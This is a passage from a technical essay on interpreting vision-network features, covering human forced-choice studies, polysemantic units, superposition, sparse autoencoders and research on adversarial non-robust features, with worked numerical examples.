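Luck also makes the contrast between the two types of picture less striking than it looks. If a researcher selects a map because it had the lowest score with feature visualisations, there is no reason to expect a low score with photographs too, unless the map itself is difficult. The 4d map's score of nine out of ten with photographs is average. The 5b map's low score with photographs is probably not luck, and its nine correct answers with feature visualisations suggest that the reference photographs were the problem. But nine correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy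 anywhere from about 60% to 98%, so the feature visualisations may have been only moderately helpful.

All of this assumes that the answers are independent, meaning that one wrong answer does not make another more likely. The same ten people judged all 45 maps, so a careless participant could have lowered many scores at once, but that doesn't seem to have happened. The margins of error that Borowski and colleagues report imply that participants' accuracies had a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with photographs and 6 with feature visualisations. Chance alone would produce about 4 and 6. Participants repeated six trials with each type of picture at the end of the experiment, but each count out of ten includes only one answer per person, so the six wrong answers for the 5b map with photographs came from six different people.

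The pictures are a more serious concern. Each participant saw a different selection of photographs, so one unlucky photograph can't explain six errors, although all the selections came from the same 110 photographs at each end of the ranking. With feature visualisations, participants seem to have seen the same pictures, since the researchers generated only ten for each map and used nine. If those nine were misleading, they could have misled everyone. The low score would then reflect those pictures rather than the map itself, and running the optimisation again might produce better ones.

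Combining the answers for several maps reduces the noise. Each block has five maps, which gives 50 answers for each type of picture. Borowski and colleagues saw no clear trend from early blocks to late ones. Only 3a and 5b, the first and last of the nine, seemed slightly more difficult than the rest, with both types of picture. But with 50 answers the standard error is still about 4 percentage points for photographs and 5 for feature visualisations, so a slight difference between blocks could also be due to chance.

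## Features whose strongest images look unlike one another

Borowski and colleagues blamed diverse reference images for the low scores on the 4d and 5b maps. But a unit's strongest images can be diverse for several reasons. The unit may respond to one concept whose appearance varies, such as a bell pepper, which can be red or green, whole or sliced. It may respond to two or more unrelated concepts. Or the images may share a property that the viewer hasn't noticed. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) describe a unit for vegetation on the horizon whose strongest images also contain unrelated things such as aeroplanes and boats.

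Better-chosen pictures can help people interpret a unit that responds to one varied concept, but no choice of pictures will reveal a single meaning in a unit that responds to both dogs and mazes.

### One concept with many appearances

The clearest examples come from the last layer of a network, where training ties each unit to a label. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) studied a version of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network whose last layer has one unit for each of 1,000 categories. The training photographs for "grocery store" include rows of fruit, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront seen from the car park. Without the label, a viewer could easily mistake the grocery store unit for a polysemantic one.

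Activation maximisation tends to mix fragments of these appearances in one picture, so the researchers made a separate one for each appearance, or *facet*. For each category, they ran its roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and recorded each photograph's 4,096 activations in a late layer. They compressed each list of activations to two coordinates and grouped the resulting points into ten clusters. Then they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster and started the search from that blurry average instead of from random noise. For the bell pepper unit, the results included a single red pepper, several yellow ones and green peppers still on the plant.

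Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to hidden layers, using the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activate each unit most. They saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the facets differed, at first in rotation and colour and later in the kind of object. They picked their examples by hand, so this is only an impression. The method can't determine how many facets a unit has, because researchers must choose the number of clusters in advance. It can also miss facets. In one case, searches that started from a photocopier and from a truck both ended in a yellow dog.

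### Mixture or shared property

One unit in the sixth layer was harder to classify. Its picture looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver, and its 15 strongest photographs included turtles, divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that it might respond to "something underwater", but they couldn't rule out a mixture of several concepts. They tried two methods that trace a unit's activation back to the pixels, but neither settled the question.

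Looking at more of the strongest photographs probably wouldn't help, because sharks and turtles are usually photographed in water, so the photographs would fit both explanations. A researcher would need photographs that show the animals without water, or water without the animals.

| New photograph | If the unit responds to underwater scenes | If it mixes turtles, divers, whales and sharks |
|---|---|---|
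| Turtle on a beach | Weak response | Strong response |
| Diver in full gear on the deck of a boat | Weak response | Strong response |
| Sunken ship with no animals or divers | Strong response | Weak response |

The test could also show that the researcher has found a shared property but misnamed it. If the unit responds as strongly to a blue-green wall as to the sunken ship, the shared property is the colour.

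If the property occupies only a small part of each photograph, cropping the photographs around the place where the unit is active may be enough to reveal it. For the vegetation unit, the crops should all show similar strips of plants, without the planes and boats. Cropping is less useful for a property that covers the whole image, such as its lighting.

It is hard to tell whether a unit responds to one varied concept or several unrelated ones, because people have to decide what counts as one concept. Testing the unit on a new kind of example can help. A unit that responds to bell peppers in general should also respond to a purple one, even if none of its strongest images show purple peppers. But there is no reason to expect a unit that responds to dogs and mazes to respond to any third thing. Some cases still have no clear answer. Dreyer and colleagues show a unit that responds to white spots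 both on dark round objects and on birds' wings, and people might disagree about whether that is one concept or two.

A small set of images can also make the images that activate a feature look more or less varied than they are. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that slightly changing the cut-off for the strongest images can replace many of them and make a feature appear to mean something else.

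### Two features in two units

Some units seem to mix concepts only because we examine units one at a time, while the network's features lie along other directions. Suppose a layer has two units and the network has learned two features, one for dogs and one for cars. A photograph of a dog gives the activations (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph of a car gives (0.6, −0.8).

The reading along the dog direction is 0.8 times the first activation plus 0.6 times the second. This gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1 for the dog and 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−0.8) = 0 for the car.

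| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Along the dog direction | Along the car direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car together | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to both dogs and cars, so the photographs that activate it most will include some of each, and a viewer will find it polysemantic. But the two features are still separate in the layer because their directions are at right angles. If we rotate the graph's axes to line up with these directions, each new axis has a single meaning.

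(This uses the activations from before the network sets negative values to zero. Afterwards, the car would be at (0.6, 0), and its reading along the dog direction would be 0.48.)

There is some evidence that rotation helps in practice. Principal components are the unit axes rotated to new perpendicular directions, chosen so that the activations vary as much as possible along the first, then the second, and so on. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares them with the units of AlexNet and concludes that explanations based on units are less complete and less interpretable.

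### Three features in two units

Rotation doesn't help if the layer holds more features than units. Suppose the network also learns a feature for mazes. Two units leave room for only two perpendicular directions, so the best it can do is to space the three features evenly, 120 degrees apart. Let dog be (1, 0), car (−0.5, 0.87) and maze (−0.5, −0.87). Reading along each direction now gives:

| Photograph | Dog | Car | Maze |
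|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Car | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Maze | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Dog and car together | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three together | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings of −0.5 are *interference*, meaning that a dog changes the car reading even though the photograph contains no car. A rotation turns all three directions together without changing the angles between them, so the interference stays at −0.5.

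No other weighted sum of the two units removes it either. A sum that gives zero for both cars and mazes would need weights at right angles to both of their directions. In two dimensions, only the weights (0, 0) satisfy this, and they give zero for dogs as well.

The bottom rows of the table show another drawback. When a dog and a car appear together, each reading falls to half its proper value, and when all three things appear, the readings fall to zero. In the rotated example, the dog and the car together each gave a full reading of 1. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition* describes a general trade-off between superposition and composition, which means representing something by combining independent features.

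### Sparsity and a threshold

The three features are still recoverable if few of them appear at once. If each photograph contains just one of a dog, a car or a maze, the reading for that feature is 1 and the other two are −0.5. Setting the negative readings to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, the correct values. Because this step isn't linear, it succeeds where a weighted sum fails.

With more features, interference can also be positive, so a threshold of zero is too low. Five evenly spaced features in two units are 72 degrees apart, so a photograph of one gives a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* makes the point that, in real networks, counting every positive reading as a sign of the feature would give too many false positives. In the five-feature example, subtracting 0.35 from each reading before setting negative values to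 zero removes the false readings and leaves 0.65 for the true one.

The drawback is that weak features can disappear. Suppose a photograph in the three-feature example has a dog at full strength and a car at 0.4. The car reading is then 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, which becomes zero.

A sparse autoencoder learns suitable directions and thresholds from the activations. In a simplified form, it calculates

$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot a + b_i), \qquad \hat{a} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

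where *a* is the list of activations, *w*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> determine when feature *i* is active, and *d*<sub>i</sub> is the direction that the feature contributes to the reconstruction *â*. A negative *b*<sub>i</sub> acts as the threshold.

The requirement to use few active features singles out the dog and car directions in the rotated example. The original unit axes also reconstruct every photograph perfectly, but describing a dog with them takes both units, while the dog direction alone is enough.

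This works only if the features sometimes occur separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a method that learns only by reconstructing activations can't reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless it makes further assumptions. Suppose that dogs and cars in the three-feature example always appear together. Every photograph of either then lies at (0.5, 0.87), and a single direction for "dog with car" reconstructs it with one active feature instead of two, so training doesn't favor splitting them.

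### Do people do better with directions than with units?

In their 2024 study, Colin and colleagues tested units and directions with the same forced-choice task. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments, two with ResNet-50 and one with VGG16, an older convolutional network. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all with units or all with directions.

The researchers chose 80 units from each network and found a matching direction for each unit. They first recorded the whole layer's activations for the 300 photographs that activate the unit most. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate each photograph's activations as a weighted sum of ten directions, with no negative numbers in the directions or weights. They picked the direction that was strongest in the most photographs, ranked the photographs along it, and took new reference images from that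 ranking. If a unit responds to dogs and mazes but most of its strongest photographs show dogs, the matching direction will probably respond to dogs.

They preferred this method to a sparse autoencoder partly because the activations they used are never negative, and an autoencoder can learn directions that such activations can never point in. They also consider it more stable.

The second and third experiments made it harder to answer by exclusion. The researchers looked for minimal images from the same ImageNet categories as the maximal ones, or from broader categories that include them. If the maximal images show monkeys, for example, the minimal ones should too.

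| Experiment | Units | Directions | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary minimal images | 78.8% | 83.5% | 4.7 |
| ResNet-50, minimal images from matching categories | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| VGG16, minimal images from matching categories | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |

People did better with directions in every comparison, by more than chance would readily explain. The advantage for ResNet-50 almost doubled with matching categories, mostly because accuracy with units fell. This would be expected if exclusion had been helping people more with units than with directions. After looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues believe that the matching only partly solved the problem, so people probably still answered some trials by exclusion.

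They also report that the advantage grows in deeper layers. This is plausible, since deeper layers represent more complex things, but these experiments don't establish it. With directions, accuracy rose with depth in both networks (correlations of 0.35 for ResNet-50 and 0.38 for VGG16). With units, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.24, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But the correlations for directions and units may not really differ. With about 80 units per network, the gap between the two correlations is roughly 1.7 standard errors for ResNet-50 and 1.0 for VGG16, if we treat them as independent.

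Directions seem to affect the network's output about as much as units do. The researchers estimated the influence of each unit and each direction, and found no significant difference for ResNet-50 and slightly more influence for the directions in VGG16. They checked this because the task could favour directions even if the network makes little use of them. Photographs that are strong along one direction produce similar activations in the layer, so they may well look alike, which is enough to make the forced choice easy.

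Each direction accounts for only part of what its unit responds to, and no one tested the other nine. Even with some of the mixing removed, people chose the wrong image in about 15% of trials with ResNet-50's directions.

The choice between units and directions can change which network looks more interpretable. ResNet-50 and VGG16 were about level when people worked with units, but ResNet-50 was ahead by 3.6 points with directions. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet-50. Their evidence is a measure of how closely a direction *d* in a layer with *p* units lines up with a single unit:

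$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

Here ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of *d*, and ‖*d*‖₂ is its Euclidean length. *H* is 1 if the direction lies along one unit and 0 if all units contribute equally. *H* averaged 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.45 for VGG16.

However, this measure doesn't distinguish superposition from rotation. The dog direction in the rotated example, (0.8, 0.6), has an *H* of only 0.03, although that layer has no superposition. The dog direction in the three-feature example, (1, 0), has an *H* of 1 despite the superposition. The lower average suggests that ResNet-50's directions combine more units, but not that the layer represents more features than it has units.

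### Splitting a unit by its inputs

PURE, a method by Dreyer and colleagues, keeps the unit but sorts its strongest images by what caused the response. The researchers assume that each feature of a polysemantic unit has its own *circuit*, the earlier units and connections that produce it. For example, a unit might respond to dogs because of signals from units that detect fur, and to mazes because of signals from units that detect straight lines.

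For each of the unit's 100 strongest images, PURE calculates how much every unit in the layer below contributed:

$$R_i = A_i \,\frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i}$$

*A*<sub>i</sub> is the activation of the lower unit *i*, and the derivative is how fast *A*<sub>k</sub>, the activation of the unit under study, changes with *A*<sub>i</sub>. PURE then groups images with similar contributions into clusters. It treats each cluster as a "virtual" unit and assigns a new image to the nearest one.

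Suppose the layer below has units for fur, straight lines and sky. The unit under study gives them weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.

| Photograph | Activations for fur, lines and sky | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Dog under an open sky | 2, 0, 4 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Maze | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 2.1, 0 |

The unit has almost the same activation for all three photographs, either 2 or 2.1. In the layer below, the activations for the two dog photographs are 4 apart, while those for the dog on grass and the maze are only 3.6 apart. Grouping the photographs into two clusters by these activations would therefore put the dog on grass with the maze. Clustering by contributions puts the two dogs together, because the sky has no effect on this unit and so adds nothing to the contributions.

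Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on units in the penultimate layer of three ResNets. They cropped each image to the part that mattered for the unit and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. In a good clustering, crops should be more similar within a cluster than between clusters. PURE did better than clustering by activations and came close to what the researchers treated as the ideal, which was clustering the crops themselves with DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. One of the units PURE split responded to both lipsticks and boars.

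No people took part in this test. The researchers assume that similarity in CLIP indicates what people find interpretable, and they say human feedback would be valuable. The assumption is reasonable because image similarity predicts people's forced-choice answers fairly well, but nobody has shown that people understand the virtual units better.

The clustering also returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, even for a unit with one meaning. Two clusters are evidence of a mixture only if they are clearly separate. Even clearly separate clusters could be facets of one concept, because red and green peppers may well activate different colour units in the layer below. PURE might be more useful for the underwater unit. If turtles, sharks and divers all activate it through the same lower units, that would be evidence that the unit responds to something they share.

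### What sparse autoencoders leave unsolved

The human experiments with units and directions used neither sparse autoencoders nor transformers. The 2026 study by Colin and colleagues used both, and people located features fairly well in all six networks, with median localizability scores between 0.71 and 0.86. But its main experiment didn't include the networks' original units, so it can't show how much the autoencoders helped. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares autoencoder directions with original units, using a score computed by an image network to estimate how close each comes to having a single meaning. It reports that autoencoders with larger dictionaries find more directions with high scores.

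A more basic problem is that an autoencoder's features depend partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a large autoencoder for a language model recurred across seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. The type of autoencoder in the 2026 study, which allows a fixed number of active features, was more sensitive to the seed than another common type.

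Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each of their six vision transformers. They counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, meaning an angle of less than 60 degrees. Between 50% (CLIP) and 84% (DINOv2) of the original features had a match in the second dictionary. Random directions in a layer with 768 units would be much farther apart, but the standard is still loose. In the rotated example, unit 1 would match both the dog direction (cosine 0.8) and the car direction (cosine 0.6).

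Keeping only the features with a match changed each network's median localizability by at most 0.033, raising it for some networks and lowering it for others. The unstable features therefore weren't noticeably harder for people to locate, and a good score from people doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same feature.

Part of the instability may arise because different axes can describe the same activations equally well. If activations in a plane are spread evenly in all directions, any pair of perpendicular axes will do, and which pair the autoencoder learns depends on the random seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern across several models and types of autoencoder. Features that changed from seed to seed tended to lie in the same low-dimensional regions. Each of these unstable features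 had little effect alone, and the stable ones carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and prediction.

A feature may not have a single meaning even if it appears to. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined more than 600 autoencoders for language models and paid special attention to *dominant* features, which account for a large share of the total activation. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature. Another then used the explanation to rank three new examples by activation, which was low for one, medium for another and high for the third. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six.

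The judge ranked all three correctly in 61.8% of cases for the most dominant quarter of features and in 64.1% for the rest. The average gap was small, but it was about 5 points for autoencoders with a fixed number of active features and not significant for two other types. A low score could also mean that the first model wrote a poor explanation, so Zhang and Wang ran a separate test on artificial data with known concepts. The dominant features were also less likely to correspond to a single concept in that test.

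Dominant features were also more often redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if the directions they contribute to the reconstruction have a cosine similarity above 0.7. Features in the most dominant quarter had, on average, 1.64 times as many redundant partners as active features overall. In one pair, one feature was active on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose". The two were rarely active together but contributed similar directions and had similar effects on the model's output.

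Zhang and Wang studied only language models and used no human judges, so it isn't clear whether autoencoders for vision networks have the same problems. If they do, a feature's strongest images may not reveal them. An autoencoder might split a dog feature into one for dogs on grass and one for dogs indoors. People could probably recognise the pattern in each feature's strongest images, but those images wouldn't show them that the other feature exists.

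## Features that match no ready human concept

Some units seem to respond to a single property, yet people can't say what it is. People may describe such a unit as matching no human concept in four different situations. The property may be visible but have no everyday name, or it may be visible but easy to overlook. It may be too faint for people to perceive. Or the unit may group images in a way that helps the network with its training task but matches no category that people use. A new word is enough to make the unit understandable only if people can already see the property.

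### Visible properties without an everyday name

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), from a series of articles in the online journal Distill, describes fifteen units in block 3a of GoogLeNet that surprised the researchers who found them. Each unit responds where fine detail on one side meets a smooth or blurry area on the other. The name refers to *spatial frequency*, how rapidly brightness alternates across an image.

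The table uses rows of eight pixels to show how this differs from an ordinary edge. For each row, the difference in brightness is the mean of the right half minus the mean of the left. The difference in detail is the average step between neighbouring pixels in the left half minus the average step in the right.

| Row of pixels | Difference in brightness | Difference in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Black beside white: 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 0 |
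| Fine stripes beside plain grey: 0, 2, 0, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fine stripes throughout: 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 0 |

An edge filter that compares the brightness of the two halves would miss the boundary in the second row, but a high-low frequency detector would respond to it.

One of these units responds most strongly to photographs showing the lattice of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird, the brushed metal of a music player beside its shiny screen, and the text of a watermark. Few people would guess what these have in common. The researchers interpreted the units as detecting fine detail next to coarse detail, and checked this in three ways. They made feature visualisations with a term that favours variety, and all of them showed this contrast. In photographs, they found that the units often respond at the edge of an object, but also where detail changes within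 one. Finally, they drew artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.

The network's weights support the same interpretation. All the detectors draw on the same two groups of units in the layer below, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse ones. Fine textures on one side of a detector's input raise its activation, and fine textures on the other side lower it. Coarse textures do the reverse. In the next block, 3b, the detectors mainly help find object boundaries. This makes sense because cameras often blur the background behind whatever is in focus.

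These units are easy to understand once someone has described them, probably because the description combines fine detail and blur, which are familiar, in a new arrangement. People can also use the description to predict how a unit will respond to a new image. However, the researchers didn't test whether people who read it do better at the forced-choice task. The description isn't quite complete, since the units that detect fine texture also respond slightly to bright greens and magentas.

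The everyday word "curve" is too vague to describe curve detectors. *Curve Detectors*, from the same series, studies ten units in block 3b of GoogLeNet. Each responds to curves that face a particular way, over a wide range of radii and largely regardless of colour or brightness. The researchers also drew artificial curves, and the most effective raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. Angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc.

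The researchers also tested their explanation by trying to rebuild the units. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that they wrote a small network by hand, using what they had learned from GoogLeNet's weights, and that its units respond to drawn curves much as the originals do. This is stronger evidence that they understand the units than finding a label that fits nine photographs.

Whether a feature has a name depends partly on whom researchers ask, because a property that sounds odd to most people may already be familiar to specialists. Photographers, for example, call the look of an out-of-focus area *bokeh*. Physiologists have long used sets of artificial shapes to learn what cells in the visual cortex respond to, and *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* used 362 of these shapes to test units in AlexNet.

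### Visible properties that people overlook

People can also miss a property they could easily name. Many of the photographs that most activate unit 379, a curve detector, show clocks, so a viewer who pays attention to objects might well call the unit a clock detector.

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated this unit. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images without a curve. The groups matched the activations well, but he had put many images that activated the unit in the last two groups. When the researchers traced the activation back through the layer below, they found subtle curves in many of these images. Cammarata had found such curves hard to judge because he began to see afterimages after sorting hundreds of images.

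The researchers conclude that the unit was sometimes better than a person at detecting curves. That may be right, but their evidence depends on the network itself. They made the tracing pictures from what activates the units in block 3a, some of which are curve detectors, so the pictures may show curves where a fresh observer would find none in the photograph. A second person could have settled the question by looking at the same images with the suspected curves marked.

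Backgrounds cause similar problems. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, points out that planes usually appear against blue, so blueness is evidence for a plane. If a unit responded to blue backgrounds, the photographs that activate it most might nearly all show planes, and most viewers would conclude that it detects planes. Testing the unit on a blue wall and on a plane in a hangar would reveal the mistake.

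Networks may also rely more on texture than people do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) mention an experiment in which other researchers removed texture information from ImageNet. Networks trained on the altered images were more robust to some kinds of image damage. This suggests that texture influenced the original networks, but not that any particular unit responds to it.

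If people fail to interpret a feature because they look in the wrong place, showing them where to look should help. Colin and colleagues already do this with heatmaps. Running the same trials with and without heatmaps would show how often this was the problem.

### Properties that people can hardly perceive

Adversarial examples suggest a more serious difficulty, that networks are sensitive to things people can't see. A change too small to notice can make a network classify a dog as a plane. Borowski and colleagues raise the possibility that the features a network really uses are imperceptible, which would make clear feature visualisations misleading.

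Ilyas and colleagues argue that this sensitivity often comes from real patterns in photographs and not from a malfunction. They define a feature very broadly, as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose there are two categories, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1. A feature is useful if *y* times *f*(*x*) is positive on average. It is *robust* if this remains true after someone makes the most damaging change δ within a size limit ε:

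$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\, y\, f(x+\delta)\Bigr] > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful on ordinary images but fails this test.

A pattern spread over many pixels can be useful to a network even if people can't see it. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. In one category, each pixel is 0.01 brighter or darker than average according to a fixed pattern, and in the other category the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.1, ten times as much, so a person would see only noise. A network can add up the pixels' differences from average, flipping the sign wherever the first category's pattern is darker. The pattern then contributes 100 or −100 to the sum, while the random variation contributes only about 10, so the network can tell the categories apart almost perfectly. But changing every pixel by 0.02 against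 the pattern turns 100 into −100, which makes the network choose the wrong category.

### How Ilyas and colleagues separated the two kinds of feature

The researchers couldn't remove non-robust features from photographs directly, so they constructed new images using a network that had gone through *adversarial training*, which means training on images altered to cause errors. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. For each training photograph, say of a dog, they took another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations in the network's penultimate layer as the dog photograph. They labelled the result "dog". Since the starting photograph was chosen at random, the only properties of the result that help predict its label should be ones that this network uses.

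These images made up the *robust dataset*. The same procedure with an ordinary network produced the *non-robust dataset*, whose images tended to look more like the random starting photographs than like the classes they were labeled as. The researchers then trained new networks on each dataset in the ordinary way and tested them on real photographs.

| Training of the new network | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Accuracy under a small attack (ε = 0.25) |
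|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial training on the original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training on the robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary training on the non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Changing only the training images made a network far more resistant to attack, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

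Another experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough on their own. The researchers altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary network put it in a different category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the new dataset is full of ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a cat labelled "dog". Yet networks trained on it did well on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. When the researchers chose the new categories at random, accuracy was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a subset of ImageNet with nine broad categories, it was 87.9%.

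In a stricter version, every category received the label of the next one in a fixed order. A network that relied on the visible content would then label cats as deer and get almost every answer wrong. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 43.7%, and only 16.2% of the answers matched the shifted labels. When an adversarially trained network guided the alterations, only 5.8% of the answers were correct and 65.5% matched the shifted labels. The new networks had evidently learned something from the tiny alterations made with the ordinary network.

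### Replies and other explanations

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects six comments on this work. Two commenters who began as sceptics independently reproduced the experiment with wrong labels, so the result seems solid, though its interpretation is less clear. Another commenter, Eric Wallace, found that networks can also learn from unaltered images that an earlier network had misclassified. Learning from labels that look wrong to people therefore doesn't require imperceptible alterations to the images.

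Nakkiran shows that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He altered images to fool one network while ten others still classified them correctly. Under one common limit on the size of the alterations, standard adversarial examples also fooled a newly trained network 82.5% of the time, but his did so only 1.7% of the time. When he repeated the stricter experiment with his images, accuracy on the correct labels was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for standard adversarial examples. An invisible pattern that strongly affects a network may therefore be peculiar to that network and carry no information about photographs. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and reply that they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features.

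Superposition offers another explanation that requires no unfamiliar property. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, point out that an attacker can change a feature's reading by slightly activating many other features that share its units. Suppose 100 features each overlap with the dog direction by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to the dog reading, but raising all 100 by that amount adds 0.5. The alteration would look like noise because it combines traces of 100 unrelated things, even if people could understand each one separately.

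The evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial attacks comes mostly from toy networks with 100 features and 20 units. In these networks, more superposition generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced superposition. Experiments on ResNet18, a real image network, could only measure superposition indirectly. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. But researchers can't directly change superposition in a real network, so it isn't clear how much of the vulnerability it causes.

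The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network stops representing non-robust features. In his toy data, he multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70, which he called non-robust, by 0.2. Adversarial training removed exactly those 70, but the set-up almost guarantees this. By a rough calculation, the attack at the highest sparsity he tested is more than four times the highest value a non-robust feature can take, so the network could hardly have used those features under attack.

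### What non-robust features imply about single units

Ilyas and colleagues trained and tested whole networks. They treated the activations in the penultimate layer as the network's features, but matched them all at once and did not sort individual units into robust and non-robust ones. Their results therefore don't show how many units respond to imperceptible patterns, or whether any unit responds only to such patterns. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they add that a useful non-robust feature may exist in the data without every network learning it.

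People may still be able to understand a non-robust feature. Such features are defined by how easily a small change can reverse their usefulness, and the experiments didn't test human perception. People can understand what curve detectors respond to, for example, even though barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve can shift the detectors' activations by several standard deviations.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) shows how this can happen. If a feature is a weighted sum of pixels, its usefulness under attack is its ordinary usefulness minus ε times its sensitivity to small changes. Suppose ε = 1, and we mix equal parts of two unrelated features and rescale the result.

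| Feature | Usefulness | Sensitivity | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible and robust | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Faint and useless | 0 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| Equal mixture | 0.57 | 3.55 | −2.99 |

The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, but its usefulness comes entirely from the visible part. A unit like this could look easy to interpret from photographs and still react strongly to invisible changes. Goh considers this a flaw in the definition. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their definition allows such mixtures, but note that mixtures can't explain the results of the stricter experiment, in which the visible part pointed to the wrong label.

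If feature maps responded mainly to imperceptible patterns, participants in the forced-choice task could not have chosen the right photograph so often. But those photographs came from the extremes of each ranking, and such patterns could still strongly influence how feature maps respond to the many photographs in between.

### Groupings that follow the training task

A network won't necessarily divide the world as people do unless its training rewards that. Ilyas and colleagues count 118 dog categories and 5 cat categories among ImageNet's 1,000. A network trained on these labels has to separate many breeds of dog, so a unit that responds to wiry coats together with folded ears might be useful. A dog breeder might recognise the combination, but most people have no category for it.

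Such a unit would differ from a polysemantic one because the combination would have a single purpose in the network, whereas dogs and mazes may share a unit only because the network has too few units to separate them. To tell whether a grouping depends on the task, researchers could train the same network with different labels and see whether a similar unit appears. Limited evidence suggests that high-low frequency detectors, though unfamiliar to people, don't depend on one set of labels. Researchers found similar units in three other networks at about the same relative depth, and likely examples in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places.

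Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, applied a similar test to non-robust features in general. They used networks trained with labels to build robust and non-robust datasets, then trained other networks on these datasets without labels. Some networks learned to fill in hidden parts of images, some to match altered copies of the same image, and others to remove added noise. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy achieved with the original photographs.

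On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the non-robust dataset scored 0.645 by this measure when networks were trained with labels, but only 0.141 when they were trained to remove noise. The robust dataset scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one kind of training, not generally useful properties of images. Both datasets came from networks trained with labels, so that origin alone doesn't explain the difference. But removing noise may be a poor test for faint patterns, because the added noise could hide them regardless of what they mean. The study also compares whole datasets, so it can't identify an individual unit whose grouping follows the task.

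### Can people learn a network's concepts?

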